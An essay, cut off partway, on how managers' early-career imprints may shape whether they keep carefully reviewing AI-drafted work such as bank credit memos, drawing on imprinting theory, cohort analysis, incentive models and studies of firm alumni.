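# Career imprinting of managers and the survival of human review habits

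## What career imprinting is and what counts as human review

Career imprinting is the lasting effect of a person's early jobs on how that person later thinks, works and manages. The best-known research on it is Monica Higgins's study of managers who left the American health-care company Baxter for young biotechnology firms. A career imprint consists of the capabilities, contacts, confidence and ways of thinking that a person picks up at an early employer and keeps after leaving.

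Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, code or analysis on request, now drafts work that managers used to get from junior colleagues, and managers still sign it. Those who learned their trade before these systems existed learned to check what people gave them. Whether they keep checking, and whether people who have never worked without AI start to, depends partly on how deeply early work imprints on a person. Almost no study has followed managers across this change, so most of the answer rests on analogy with older imprints, and the strength of that analogy depends on how sound its concepts are.

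### How a job leaves a mark

The usual definition of imprinting comes from a 2013 review by Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik, *Imprinting: Toward a Multilevel Theory*. During a short "sensitive period", a person, firm or industry is unusually open to influence and takes on characteristics that reflect its surroundings, and these characteristics persist even after the surroundings have changed a good deal. The word comes from research on animal behaviour, where it described how newly hatched goslings attach themselves to the first moving thing they see. Arthur Stinchcombe applied the idea to organizations, though he didn't use the word, in a 1965 essay on why organizations that began in the same era still resemble one another decades later.

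Under this definition, a period is sensitive only if the same experience leaves a deeper mark then than it would at another time. If a strict employer changes a twenty-three-year-old and a fifty-year-old equally, that is not evidence of a sensitive period. The effect must also persist after the surroundings change. A junior banker who checks every figure because her bank insists on it, and who stops when she moves to a laxer bank, was following a rule. Researchers are so interested in people who have changed employers because only a change of surroundings can reveal an imprint. Marquis and Tilcsik also tie sensitive periods to transitions, so one person may go through several. A first job is the most obvious candidate, and a first post as a manager could be another.

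The imprint can come from economic conditions, from the employer's norms and routines, or from particular people. Someone who joins a consulting firm in a year with few projects and tight budgets may learn to make do with little and still work that way when money is plentiful. A trainee at a bank where every loan proposal needs a second analyst's initials may come to see a proposal without them as unfinished. A senior colleague who hands back a first draft with one wrong number circled can teach a new employee to check the numbers, even if no manual requires it.

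*Remembrance of Things Past* (Tilcsik, 2012), a dissertation on two professional service firms, examines the resources a firm had when a newcomer arrived and the newcomer's first position in its network. According to Tilcsik, research on individuals has concentrated instead on mentors and coworkers. Tilcsik's main proposition is that an imprint helps or hinders later performance depending on how well it fits present conditions. By analogy, a review habit that a manager learned on human drafts could survive intact but suit machine drafts badly, for instance if the manager treats careless writing as a warning of careless figures.

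### Selection, ageing and the calendar

Suppose the former employees of one strict bank are careful managers ten years later, wherever they work. The bank may have made them careful, or careful people may have applied there and the bank hired the most careful of them. The second explanation, called selection, is hard to rule out because nobody assigns graduates to employers at random. Researchers can partly address it by using circumstances that people did not choose, such as the state of the economy when they entered the job market. Studies of chief executives who started out in recessions use this approach.

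Comparing people who started work in different decades is also difficult because differences between them can have several sources. *Age period cohort analysis* (Bell, 2020) distinguishes age effects, which come with getting older, from period effects, which come from the year of measurement, and cohort effects, which come from the generation a person belongs to. If the era in which people start work leaves an imprint on them, it should appear as a cohort effect.

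In a hypothetical 2026 survey, managers report how many of every ten AI-drafted reports they read in full before approving them. Fifty-year-olds answer eight and thirty-year-olds answer four. This gap could be a cohort effect, where people who learned to work before AI check more, or an age effect, where people check more as they get older, perhaps because they regret some past approvals. If nothing else changes, today's thirty-year-olds will still answer four in 2046 if the gap is purely a cohort effect, but eight if it is purely an age effect. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The survey year can't explain the gap because it is the same for everyone, though an event that year, such as a scandal over an AI error, may have shifted both answers.

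Following the thirty-year-olds for a decade does not settle the matter. Suppose that by 2036 they have moved from four to six. They may have aged into it, or something about those ten years may have made everyone check more. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, put this in symbols. Let α be the effect of being a year older, π the effect of one more calendar year and γ the effect of being born a year later. A one-year survey gives only α − γ. Following one cohort gives only α + π. In the example both come to 0.2 reports a year, which makes two equations with three unknowns, and all of these worlds fit:

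| | One year older (α) | One calendar year later (π) | Born one year later (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check more as they age | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Newer cohorts check less, while everyone checks more each year | 0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| A mixture | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Age equals the current year minus the year of birth, so researchers cannot vary one of the three while holding the other two fixed. Counting from the first job instead of from birth does not help, because years of experience equal the current year minus the starting year. A larger sample does not help either. Bell concludes that only assumptions from outside the data can decide between the competing explanations, and that researchers should state those assumptions openly.

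The problem affects only steady trends, and Fosse and Winship point out that departures from a straight line are identifiable. Generative AI arrived abruptly, so its effects may include such departures. Suppose repeated surveys found a sharp drop in checking at age twenty-six in 2026 and the same drop at age thirty-six in 2036. The drop would have stayed with the same birth cohort, and ageing would be a poor explanation for it. But nobody can have ten years of such surveys yet.

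The distinction matters because a bank could lose its review norm, the shared expectation that somebody will check, through staff turnover alone, without any manager deciding to stop checking. Fosse and Winship recall the demographer Norman Ryder's 1965 argument that a society can change a great deal even if none of its members do, because some people leave and others arrive.

### What a reviewer needs

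Human review means that a person examines a piece of work or a decision before it takes effect, with the power to change or stop it. It is narrower than "human oversight", the more common term in law and research. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as deliberate human monitoring of an AI system and intervention to reduce risk. Their definition also covers a developer who watches for a slow decline in accuracy and a compliance officer who orders the system's retraining. Human review is closest to what they call real-time oversight, where someone can correct or halt a single output before it does harm.

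Lending offers a good example. McKinsey's *Banking on gen AI in the credit business* reports that bank executives see particular potential for generative AI in drafting credit memos, the documents that set out the case for a loan. One European bank's credit risk team already produces memos with AI, according to *A Bank Uses AI Backed by Trusted Data* (2026), a case study by the vendor S&P Global. Suppose such a memo recommends lending two million euros to a furniture maker. The AI has counted the one-off sale of a warehouse as ordinary earnings, so the company seems able to cover its interest payments comfortably when it barely can. The memo reads well, and a manager has to sign it.

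To stop this loan, she needs the inclination to open the company's accounts instead of trusting the summary. She also needs the review skill to see that part of the earnings will not recur, the authority to send the memo back, and the half hour it takes to find the problem.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, draw on philosophy and psychology to reach a similar division. They hold that a person's oversight is effective if and only if she has causal power (she can make a difference), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation), self-control (she can choose an action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (she wants to reduce the risk). The first three together make her morally responsible for the outcome, but she will not be effective if she is unwilling to make the effort. Causal power is roughly authority. Epistemic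 access depends on skill, on time and on what the system shows her. Inclination covers fitting intentions and much of self-control, though if a job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the lapse is hardly her fault. Gaube and colleagues likewise list authority, skills and willingness separately among the things that enable an overseer to act.

In real cases, the parts of human review have failed more or less separately. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, describes several such cases in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it only on paper, because they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged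 or forbade overrides. In the Basque Country, the problem was mainly a lack of skill, as judges and police officers used a tool for predicting partner violence, often without enough training to interpret its scores.

EDPS uses Robodebt as its example for inclination. This Australian scheme matched tax and welfare records and sent people debt notices. Staff had the theoretical power and the understanding to stop a wrong notice, but many passed notices through without proper review. The example also involves a lack of time, because management had set targets for the volume of notices, and such targets reduce the time staff have for review as well as their willingness to do it.

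A manager may be inclined to examine every memo closely but look only for what her employer cares about. In a study that EDPS describes, 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending made decisions, some of them with advice from an AI system. One version of the system reduced bias and another did not. The participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

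The law on automated decisions distinguishes real human review from review in name only. It protects people rather than companies, but the same test can be applied to a company's own reviews. Under UK provisions that took effect on 5 February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if it involved no meaningful human involvement, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, explains that this involvement requires a person with real influence over the decision before it applies, and with the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The EU test, as described in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* from the AEPD, the Spanish regulator, also requires both authority and competence.

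In one of the ICO's cases, a recruiting manager was told in training to review every candidate's score. He reads the "green" candidates properly but only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections automated, even though a human clicked the button. Most of the employers the ICO had looked at (more than 30, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*) believed that their tools merely supported human decisions. The group is small, but this suggests that employers are poor judges of whether review is taking place.

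Over a career, a manager can keep one part of human review and lose another. The manager at the bank, for example, might have started in 2004 and spent three years taking company accounts apart by hand. After five hundred clean memos from the AI, she may still be able to spot the warehouse sale but have stopped looking. Sterz and colleagues call this "learned carelessness" and note that it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system works reliably. Or she may still open every set of accounts, as her first boss taught her, but be so out of practice that she misses the sale. Or she may have kept both the habit and the skill, but the bank now sends her forty memos a day, too many to review properly. In all three cases, she signs off on the same bad loan.

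An imprint could preserve a manager's inclination to do human review and her skill at it, but her authority and time to do it come from her present employer. Even a very durable imprint would therefore not be enough to keep human review going.

Evidence about one part of human review is weak evidence about the others. A survey that asks managers how often they check measures only the inclination they say they have. An experiment with planted errors measures inclination and skill together, since a manager who misses an error may have lacked either. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) has separate headings for authorisation, time for review, expertise and critical awareness. It recommends periodically testing operators without the system's help, which comes close to measuring skill alone. It also recommends inserting simulated anomalies into the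 work, which tests whether operators are paying attention.

### The two cohorts

The pre-AI cohort spent their first working years without generative AI in common use, roughly before 2023. (OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.) The AI-native cohort could use generative AI during their studies or first working years.

The boundary between cohorts is a convention. Bell remarks that there is often little reason for the particular years at which generations are said to begin and end, and this boundary is also blurred. Someone who took a first job in 2021 worked for perhaps two years without AI and has worked with it since. A trainee who joined a bank in 2024 after an AI-assisted degree may have found the tools blocked and trained without them. The pre-AI cohort also includes both people who began with paper ledgers in 1985 and people who began with shared spreadsheets in 2019.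 Imprinting depends on what a person worked with during the sensitive period, and the starting year is only a proxy for that.

A graduate who started work at twenty-two in the summer of 2023 is about twenty-five at the end of 2026, with a little over three years of experience. That is enough to lead a small team in some firms, but probably not enough to approve a two-million-euro loan in most banks. The AI-native cohort has only begun to reach management, so evidence about how its members review work has to come mostly from students, trainees and junior staff. Nearly all of these people are young, so any comparison with the pre-AI cohort also compares ages. People who changed careers and took their first office job at forty in 2024 are a partial exception. Data on them can separate age from starting year, but can't separate the effect of starting with AI from the effect of inexperience, because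 they are beginners too.

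## Three views of what will happen to human review as managers change

The AI-native cohort is not yet in charge, so forecasts of how its members will review work rest on arguments, and those in print support three views. The formation view is that human review depends on people who learned their work unaided, so it will fade as they retire. The incentives view is that managers review as much as their employers, regulators and competitors make worthwhile, regardless of when they began their careers. The adaptation view is that people who grow up with AI learn its faults and build their own checks, which may suit machine output better than the old ones.

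Suppose the bank manager who started in 2004 retires in 2045, and a colleague who started in 2024 takes over approving loans. On the formation view, he signs AI-drafted memos that he can't really assess. On the incentives view, he checks about as much as she would have in the same post. On the adaptation view, he reads less than she did but has set up tests that catch errors she would have missed.

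Most researchers who support one of these views defend only one or two of its premises, and few compare cohorts.

### Review fades as the pre-AI cohort retires

The formation view is older than generative AI. Bainbridge (1983), writing about automated industrial processes, reported a concern that the automated systems of the time were "riding on" the skills of the people who monitored them. Those people had once run the processes by hand, and nobody could expect later operators to have the same skills. Applied to managers, the argument goes:

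1. To find what is wrong with a piece of work, a person has to know how to do that work.
2. People learn this mainly by doing the work without help, and they learn most of it in their first years.
3. The same experience makes them inclined to check, because they have made the mistakes themselves.
4. The pre-AI cohort had such years. The AI-native cohort does much of the same work with AI from the start.
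5. Few employers will pay for unaided practice once AI can do the work faster.
6. Therefore, as pre-AI managers retire, fewer and fewer people will be able and inclined to do human review, and it will fade even where procedures still require it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, defend the first two premises. They argue that a person needs solid knowledge of a task to step in when automation fails, and that people who use AI agents (systems that carry out many steps with little direction) may never acquire it. Similar worries appear well beyond software. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) warns of a generation of scientists who can operate their tools without being able to question them. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) raises the risk that early-career professionals in general will stop improving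 before they have the judgment to assess a machine's output.

The business journalist Saha (2026) states the fourth premise most plainly in *AI-native workers are forcing managers to earn their relevance*. Experienced people who took up AI have "an independent reference point" because they remember what it took to produce a first draft without it. Saha also thinks it is far too early to say what kind of leaders the newcomers will become.

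The most developed version is a mathematical model of a firm with junior and senior staff, from Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*. It borrows a rule for how skill changes from earlier work by Caosun and Aral:

dS/dt = κ[S̄(1 − u) − S]

Here S is a worker's skill, S̄ is the highest skill she could reach, u is the share of her work that she delegates to AI, and κ is the speed at which she learns and forgets. Her skill stops changing when it reaches S̄(1 − u), so a trainee who delegates 80% of the work levels off at a fifth of her potential. Each act of delegation can be sensible, because the AI is usually right, but delegating throughout a career can still leave her less skilled. Catrinescu adds that only work the AI can't do turns juniors into seniors, and there is less such work as AI improves. In the model's main scenario, the firm has too few seniors from 2032 on.

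But the rule contains no sensitive period. If a manager starts with full skill and then delegates 80% of her work, her skill also sinks towards a fifth of its potential. If κ were 0.2 a year, the gap between her and the trainee would halve about every three and a half years. Catrinescu's seniors stay better than the juniors because the model holds their skill at its maximum. Catrinescu calls this a simplification and cites evidence that experienced people lose skill too. So the formation view's cohort difference will last only if early practice leaves an imprint that resists forgetting, or if pre-AI managers keep doing a good deal of work by hand. Otherwise, review may fade well before those managers retire.

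The fifth premise is a guess about employers, and most people who hold the formation view want to prove it wrong. Catrinescu shows that a firm can keep producing seniors if it gives juniors work that the AI doesn't cover and accepts lower quality from them for a while. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their underlying task without AI. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. They include the sustainability of workforce capability among the eight things they would examine in an organization that builds software with AI.

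### Managers review what they have reason to review

Someone who holds the incentives view can accept that people trained to work by hand are better at finding errors, but would still expect human review to depend on whether anyone has a reason to look for them.

1. Careful review costs a manager time and effort.
2. How much of it she does depends on what her present employer, its regulators and its competitors reward or punish.
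3. As AI becomes more reliable, each review finds fewer errors, so it costs more to motivate people to do it.
4. Two managers who face the same rewards and penalties will review about equally, even if they started work twenty years apart.
5. Therefore the cohort matters little. Review could vanish while pre-AI managers are still in charge, or last long after they have gone.

The third premise has the best theoretical support. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes research in which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon find that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. On this account, professional norms alone won't keep people attentive when the AI hardly ever fails. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a more general result. The AI errs with probability p, and a reviewer who puts in effort e catches an error with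 probability q(e), so the final output is wrong with probability p(1 − q(e)). If pay depends only on whether the output is right, effort can affect pay only when the AI errs. As p approaches zero, the pay needed to sustain any effort grows without limit.

Suppose that properly checking a memo takes an analyst at the bank effort that he values at €20, and that a proper check always finds any error. The bank pays him a bonus for each approved memo that turns out to be right. If one memo in ten contains an error, checking raises his chance of the bonus by ten percentage points, so a bonus of €200 is just enough to make checking worthwhile. If one memo in a thousand contains an error, the bonus has to be €20,000. The bank can bring the required bonus back down to €200, however good the AI becomes, by planting a known error in one memo in ten and paying him for catching it.

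*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) supports the second premise by attributing much overreliance to badly designed incentives rather than to anything inherent in people or AI. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. According to *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), organizational pressure can reduce review to confirmation while the formal reviewer stays in place.

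Review already shows signs of disappearing under managers who trained without AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the leading AI laboratories as moving away from human review of code because AI produces more of it than people can read. Nearly everyone who runs these laboratories began work before 2023, so a new cohort of managers can't be the reason. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the same wherever a person has to approve every AI decision. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that requiring such approval gives up most of the benefit of automation, so either the person becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins.

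They also think market forces will keep people in control in other ways, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and that regulation should help. Rules can outlast the people who wrote them. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that a licensed American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status. That requirement applies regardless of the operator's age, and legal duties of oversight could bind managers who use AI in the same way.

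The fourth premise is the weak one, and the researchers who support the other three don't argue for it. Norms may help sustain review even if they are not enough on their own, and two managers may respond differently to the same bonus. Managers also set incentives. A head of credit decides how many memos an analyst has to clear in a day, and she may allow more time for each because her own first boss did. In that case her early career shapes the rewards that everyone below her faces, so the incentives view would be right about the analysts but wrong about her.

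### People who grow up with AI build their own checks

The adaptation view disputes the assumption that checking learned on human work is the right kind of checking for AI.

1. AI makes different errors from people. It can invent a source, for example, in the same fluent prose that it uses for a real one.
2. People learn to recognize such errors mainly by using AI a lot and sometimes getting caught out.
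3. The AI-native cohort has this experience early, before its members have to approve anything important.
4. Pre-AI managers formed their habits on slower, human work. Some of these habits, such as reading every line, can't keep up with AI output or don't fit it.
5. Therefore AI-native managers will review at least as well as their predecessors, though they will do it differently.

Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, support the second premise with a year of students' conversations with ChatGPT. They argue that students learn "repair literacy", the ability to diagnose AI failures and recover from them, through use because hardly anyone teaches it. Some engineers in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) also describe learning from their early over-trust. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), law students who had encountered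 several fabricated citations reported checking more than those who had encountered none, though students who check more will also find more fabrications.

Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, come closest to the whole argument. The thirteen interns and junior developers they interviewed in Brazil mostly used AI where they could check the result and avoided it where they couldn't. Bastos and Ribeiro conclude that newcomers each work out this rule for themselves instead of inheriting it from seniors.

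*When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026) supports the fourth premise with interviews of five practitioners who already supervise AI-written code. They are moving from line-by-line reading to several layers of checks. They write down their conventions so that the AI can follow them, let automated tests reject code that breaks the rules, and reserve human attention for design and high-stakes work. One would accept a short-lived prototype that nobody understands line by line, but wants every statement in a database migration to be understood precisely. Tilcsik's proposition about fit would predict this shift, since a habit that suited scarce, handwritten code suits abundant code less well.

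The adaptation view is more convincing for errors that surface quickly. A developer whose code crashes can learn from it the same afternoon. But the error in the memo that counted a warehouse sale as ordinary earnings doesn't surface until the furniture maker misses a payment, perhaps three years later, and by then the manager may have changed jobs. A person can also know AI's typical faults and still lack the accounting knowledge to spot this one. One of the developers in Brazil let AI implement a business rule he hadn't mastered in a financial project, and the client noticed the error. Bastos and Ribeiro themselves describe a "formative paradox", in which AI makes learning shallower just as employers start to demand critical judgment. Two of Stolze and Strässle's practitioners doubted that less experienced developers could sustain the new kind of oversight.

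Which view is right also depends on how human review is defined. An automated test that blocks faulty code checks the work without anyone examining it. If AI-native managers mostly rely on such tests and on later audits, the work might stay as safe as before while human review in the strict sense declines. The adaptation view would then be right about safety, and the formation view would be right that the older practice was dying out.

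### Whether review is still worth its cost

Some of the human review that people worry about losing may not be worth keeping. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, find that the best policy in their setting lets AI decide the cases it is confident about and sends the uncertain ones to people. Automation and human judgment both add value, but once cases are divided this way, giving people the AI's predictions adds almost nothing. In a legal survey cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people largely can't do what the policies require. *READY or Not* (2026) recommends that organizations measure how often their reviewers succeed, or at least state what they assume.

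Review pays for itself if p × q × L is greater than c, where p is the chance of an error, q the chance that the reviewer catches it, L the loss this prevents and c the cost of the review. Suppose one memo in a thousand has a serious error, a reviewer catches half of them, and each review takes half an hour of her time, which costs €50. If a bad loan to the furniture maker would lose the bank €500,000, reviewing the memo saves €250 on average, well above the cost. For a small overdraft that could lose €2,500, it saves only €1.25. The AI's error rate is the same in both cases, so we can't conclude from reliability alone that review has become pointless.

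The usual reply is that review exists to catch rare, costly errors. Mitchell and colleagues add that automation leaves people least prepared for these cases, so q doesn't stay at a half. *The Institutional Window* (2026) restates a result by Singh and colleagues that makes this precise. To keep their skill constant, people must work through a share of cases equal to γ/(φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the rate at which people learn from handling its failures and γ is the rate at which unused skill erodes. People therefore need to practice on a larger share of cases as the AI improves. With φ at 1 and γ at 0.1, the share is 50% when the AI fails one time in ten, and 91% when it fails one time in a hundred.

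This assumes that people learn only from failures. *The Institutional Window* also considers that checking a correct output may teach something. If it teaches half as much as handling a failure, the 91% falls to about 17%. Training exercises might reduce it further, since Gan and Gan argue that simulations and designed exercises can replace routine work if they produce the same learning. The reply is a good argument for keeping people able to review, but a weaker one for having them review everything.

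Judging review by ordinary performance can also be misleading. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, an organization with an excellent automated checker finds 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the organization has let its people's skill decline. With a poorer checker, it finds 86.8% while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because practice costs money, not because they are complacent.

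Selective review has its own weakness because AI can be confidently wrong. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, three chatbots each made between 4 and 19 high-confidence errors on 60 legal cases. If only uncertain cases went to people, nobody would review any of those errors. Also, a bank deciding whether review is worth the cost will count its own losses, not those of an applicant it wrongly turns down.

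### Where the views part

The three views disagree on five questions that evidence can address.

| | Formation view | Incentives view | Adaptation view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the first job cause the difference? | Yes. Unaided early work builds both the skill and the inclination to check. | Mostly not. Selection and present jobs explain most of it. | Yes, but early work with AI also builds useful checks. |
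| How long does the effect last? | For most of a career, even at a lax employer. | Until the manager's rewards change. | Long enough for old habits to outlive their usefulness. |
| Can early work imprint checking? | Yes, if people did the work unaided. | Hardly, because checking costs effort every day. | Yes, but the habit suits the material on which it formed. |
| Do the cohorts differ now? | Yes. AI-native staff miss more errors, especially without AI. | Very little, in the same job under the same rewards. | Yes. AI-native staff read less but catch more of AI's typical errors. |
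| Do managers hand on review norms? | They can hand on the rule, but not the skill behind it. | The norm lasts wherever employers reward it. | Only in part. Newcomers build their own and may teach their seniors. |

The second question is the clearest test of the formation and incentives views. A manager who leaves a strict bank for a lax one would keep checking if the formation view is right, and stop if the incentives view is right. Doctors who move between regions provide a similar test in medicine.

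The third question needs its own evidence even if early jobs leave strong imprints of other kinds. An executive who learned to dislike debt acts on that dislike a few times a year, with little effort, but a manager who learned to check memos has to spend half an hour on each one, usually to find nothing. The checking habit therefore seems easier to lose. A study of auditors comes closest to directly testing whether it can form early.

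A difference between the cohorts today would not settle the fourth question. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), developers with more experience reported reading AI-written code more carefully, though the correlation was modest (0.27). The formation view predicts this, but the incentives view could also explain it, because experienced developers may be held responsible for more when something breaks. On the adaptation view, careful reading is not the right measure. A better test would give both cohorts the same AI output with planted errors, under the same rewards, and count the errors each finds. Even then, the AI-native participants would have fewer years of experience.

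The answer to the last question depends a good deal on whether juniors and seniors still talk about the work. Saha observes that AI-native employees ask the AI first, and so miss what a colleague would have told them along with the answer. The juniors in Brazil still went to their seniors, but most had stopped asking how to write something and asked about business rules and design instead. One now asks whether what he has built is right by the company's rules. That is a request for review, and it may pass on a norm better than the old questions did. The business school IMD reports that some firms have begun to require something similar, expecting juniors to hand in the AI's output together with what they changed, what they doubt and what still needs checking. A manager of either cohort can teach a junior to fill in that list, but only if the manager can tell when an item is missing.

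## What people carry away from a formative employer

The three views disagree about whether an early job changes managers or merely attracts people who already differ. Research on the alumni of particular firms bears directly on this question, though none of it concerns human review. It covers other things that people might carry from one firm to the next, such as a taste for running young companies, a readiness to promote women or a way of dealing with customers.

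### Baxter's alumni in biotechnology

In her book *Career Imprints* (2005), Higgins traces a group of biotechnology managers, whom she calls the "Baxter boys", back to Baxter, a maker of intravenous solutions and other hospital supplies. Baxter hired young business-school graduates and soon sent some of them abroad to run subsidiaries. Henri Termeer, who later led the biotechnology company Genzyme, ran Baxter's German business in his early thirties. These managers had to find staff, win customers and deal with officials with little help from headquarters, much as the head of a young biotechnology firm must.

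Higgins divides a career imprint into four parts: capabilities, connections, confidence and cognition. In Bridgespan's interview *Career Imprinting* (2016), she describes confidence as trust in particular ways of learning, and cognition as assumptions about the best way to work. Someone who had run a foreign subsidiary might come away able to negotiate with a health ministry, friendly with the people who ran the subsidiaries in neighboring countries, unafraid of unfamiliar jobs, and convinced that the person on the spot should decide.

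In these terms, review skill is a capability. The inclination to check is closer to cognition, because it depends on what a person thinks finished work looks like. But a strong imprint does not necessarily favor review. A manager who learned at thirty that the person closest to the situation should decide may have little patience with requiring a second person's approval.

Higgins attributes the strength of an imprint to place, people and paths. Place is the employer, and she thinks a strong culture strengthens imprinting. People differ in how susceptible they are, and they are more impressionable when young. Paths are the jobs they move through. If an employer hires many people and gives them similar work, they reinforce one another's learning. By her reasoning, a bank whose thirty trainees spend two years analysing company accounts together should leave a stronger imprint than one that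 spreads its trainees across departments.

She also distinguishes an imprint from a firm's culture, which can stay the same for a long time. An imprint is specific to a time as well as a place, so people who trained at the same bank in 2004 and in 2024 may carry different imprints.

The book compares the imprint Baxter left on its managers with those of three other large health-care companies, Merck, Johnson & Johnson and Abbott. If alumni of all four had been alike, experience in the industry would have been enough to explain the similarity. The differences between them suggest that the employer matters, but the four companies may also have hired different kinds of people.

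Higgins's study also has the drawback of starting from successful managers. To learn how Baxter changed people, we would need to know about everyone who held those early postings, including those who stayed at Baxter and those whose start-ups failed. A graduate willing to run an office in a country he has never seen might have joined a start-up anyway. The study is therefore better evidence of what an imprint can contain than of how much an employer changes people.

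### Lawyers who start their own firms

Phillips (2005), in *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality*, studied one practice, promoting women to partner. He used annual directories to follow 421 law firms founded in Silicon Valley after 1962. In 134 of them, the founders had come from another local firm, which he calls the parent.

He measured the share of the parent firm's years, up to the founder's departure, in which it had at least one woman partner, and did the same for women associates, the junior lawyers who hope to become partners. He then recorded the year in which the new firm first had a woman partner. Founders promoted a woman sooner if their parent firm had a longer record of women partners, and later or never if it had long employed women only as associates.

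In his main model, if the parent had women partners for an extra ten percentage points of its history, the new firm's yearly rate of promoting a first woman was about 2.4 times as high. The same increase for women associates roughly halved the rate. But only 18 of the 134 firms had a woman partner by 1996, and the model estimates thirty effects from those 18 cases, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

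Phillips also examined how the practice passes from a parent firm to a new one. Founders who had spent more years working alongside women partners were not clearly more likely to promote women. He did find such an effect among all-male founding teams, but he advises caution because there were so few cases. The parent's record still mattered, and in about a quarter of the sample the parent had once had women partners but the founders had never worked there at the same time as one. This suggests that founders copy routines, such as how a firm assigns cases or counts hours, more than they follow a personal example. The effect of women partners was also stronger when the new firm's ratio of associates to partners was similar to its parent's. But Phillips did not observe founders copying any particular routine.

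The parent firm's record of having women partners affected former associates more than former partners. If the parent had women partners for half its history, the effect was 2.84 times as strong for former associates. Phillips reasons that associates have usually seen only one way of running a firm and need to look legitimate to clients, while partners often leave because they disagree with how the firm works. He holds the founders' average age constant, so the difference reflects rank more than youth and only loosely supports the idea of a sensitive period.

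By analogy, a founder who trained at a bank where every loan needs a second analyst's initials may write that rule into her own firm without thinking about it. Phillips points out that founders can copy a routine without knowing its effects. For example, a founder may adopt her old firm's generous maternity leave along with its practice of passing over women who take it. She could likewise copy the box for the second analyst's initials but not the reading that should come first. Unlike a founder, who can choose her own rules, a manager who joins an existing bank has to work with the rules she finds there.

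### Early mentors

McEvily, Jaffee and Tortoriello (2012), in *Not All Bridging Ties Are Equal*, studied Nashville's legal industry from 1933 to 1978. A bridging tie connects people who would otherwise move in separate circles. Earlier research had found that such ties decay quickly, so the study examined when they still affect a firm years later. According to Tilcsik's summary in *How does your early career imprint shape your future success?*, an early connection to someone with a lot of practical knowledge influences how lawyers practice and manage, and how quickly they can grow their firms once they are partners.

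The outcome here is a firm's growth, which is only indirect evidence of a habit. An experienced mentor can teach a young lawyer how to run a practice, but can also refer clients to her, and either would help her firm grow.

Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017), in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, studied a more specific practice, academic scientists' patenting of their discoveries. Scientists choose their mentors, so a scientist who patents as her mentor did may have wanted to patent all along. But people choose a mentor for only a few reasons, in this case mainly location and field of research, and don't consider all of the mentor's other interests and attitudes. If two scientists wanted the same field and city, and neither thought about patents, which of them got a mentor who patents is close to chance. A later difference in their own patenting is evidence of the mentor's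 influence. Liu and colleagues found that scientists did adopt their mentors' approach to patenting, although they had not chosen their mentors for it.

The argument holds only if researchers measure the reasons for the choice in enough detail. Someone who hopes to develop drugs may pick a subfield where patents are common. If researchers recorded her field only as "biology", they would mistake her ambition for her mentor's influence.

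In *Social Influence in Career Choice*, Eesley and Wang studied an entrepreneurship class in which students received mentors at random, so selection cannot explain the results. Students whose mentor was an entrepreneur were more likely to take up an entrepreneurial career than the other students, particularly if their parents were not entrepreneurs. The experiment shows that early contact can change which career people choose, but not that it can keep them doing a tedious task for decades.

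### Women executives and their first boards

A first executive post is another transition at which people may be open to influence. Using Dutch register data, Wiersma, Lippényi and Abendroth (2025) conclude in *Change Agents with a Past* that women executives do more for women employees if they began their executive careers among other women. Wiersma's doctoral thesis, *Imprints at Work* (2025), contains an earlier version of the study, based on about 15 million yearly observations of employees from 2010 to 2019.

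In the thesis, a board has a "representation imprint" if at least one of its directors started on a board with two or more women. Wiersma followed employees who stayed in the same job while the board above them changed, so fixed differences between employees cannot explain the results. The table shows what her estimates imply when the share of women on a board rises from none to half.

| | Women's hourly wages relative to men's | Women's chance of a permanent contract relative to men's |
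|---|---|---|
| Board without the imprint | About 1.2% lower | About 0.5 percentage points lower |
| Board with the imprint | About 0.4% higher | About 3 percentage points higher |

Having started under a woman chief executive made a smaller difference in the same direction.

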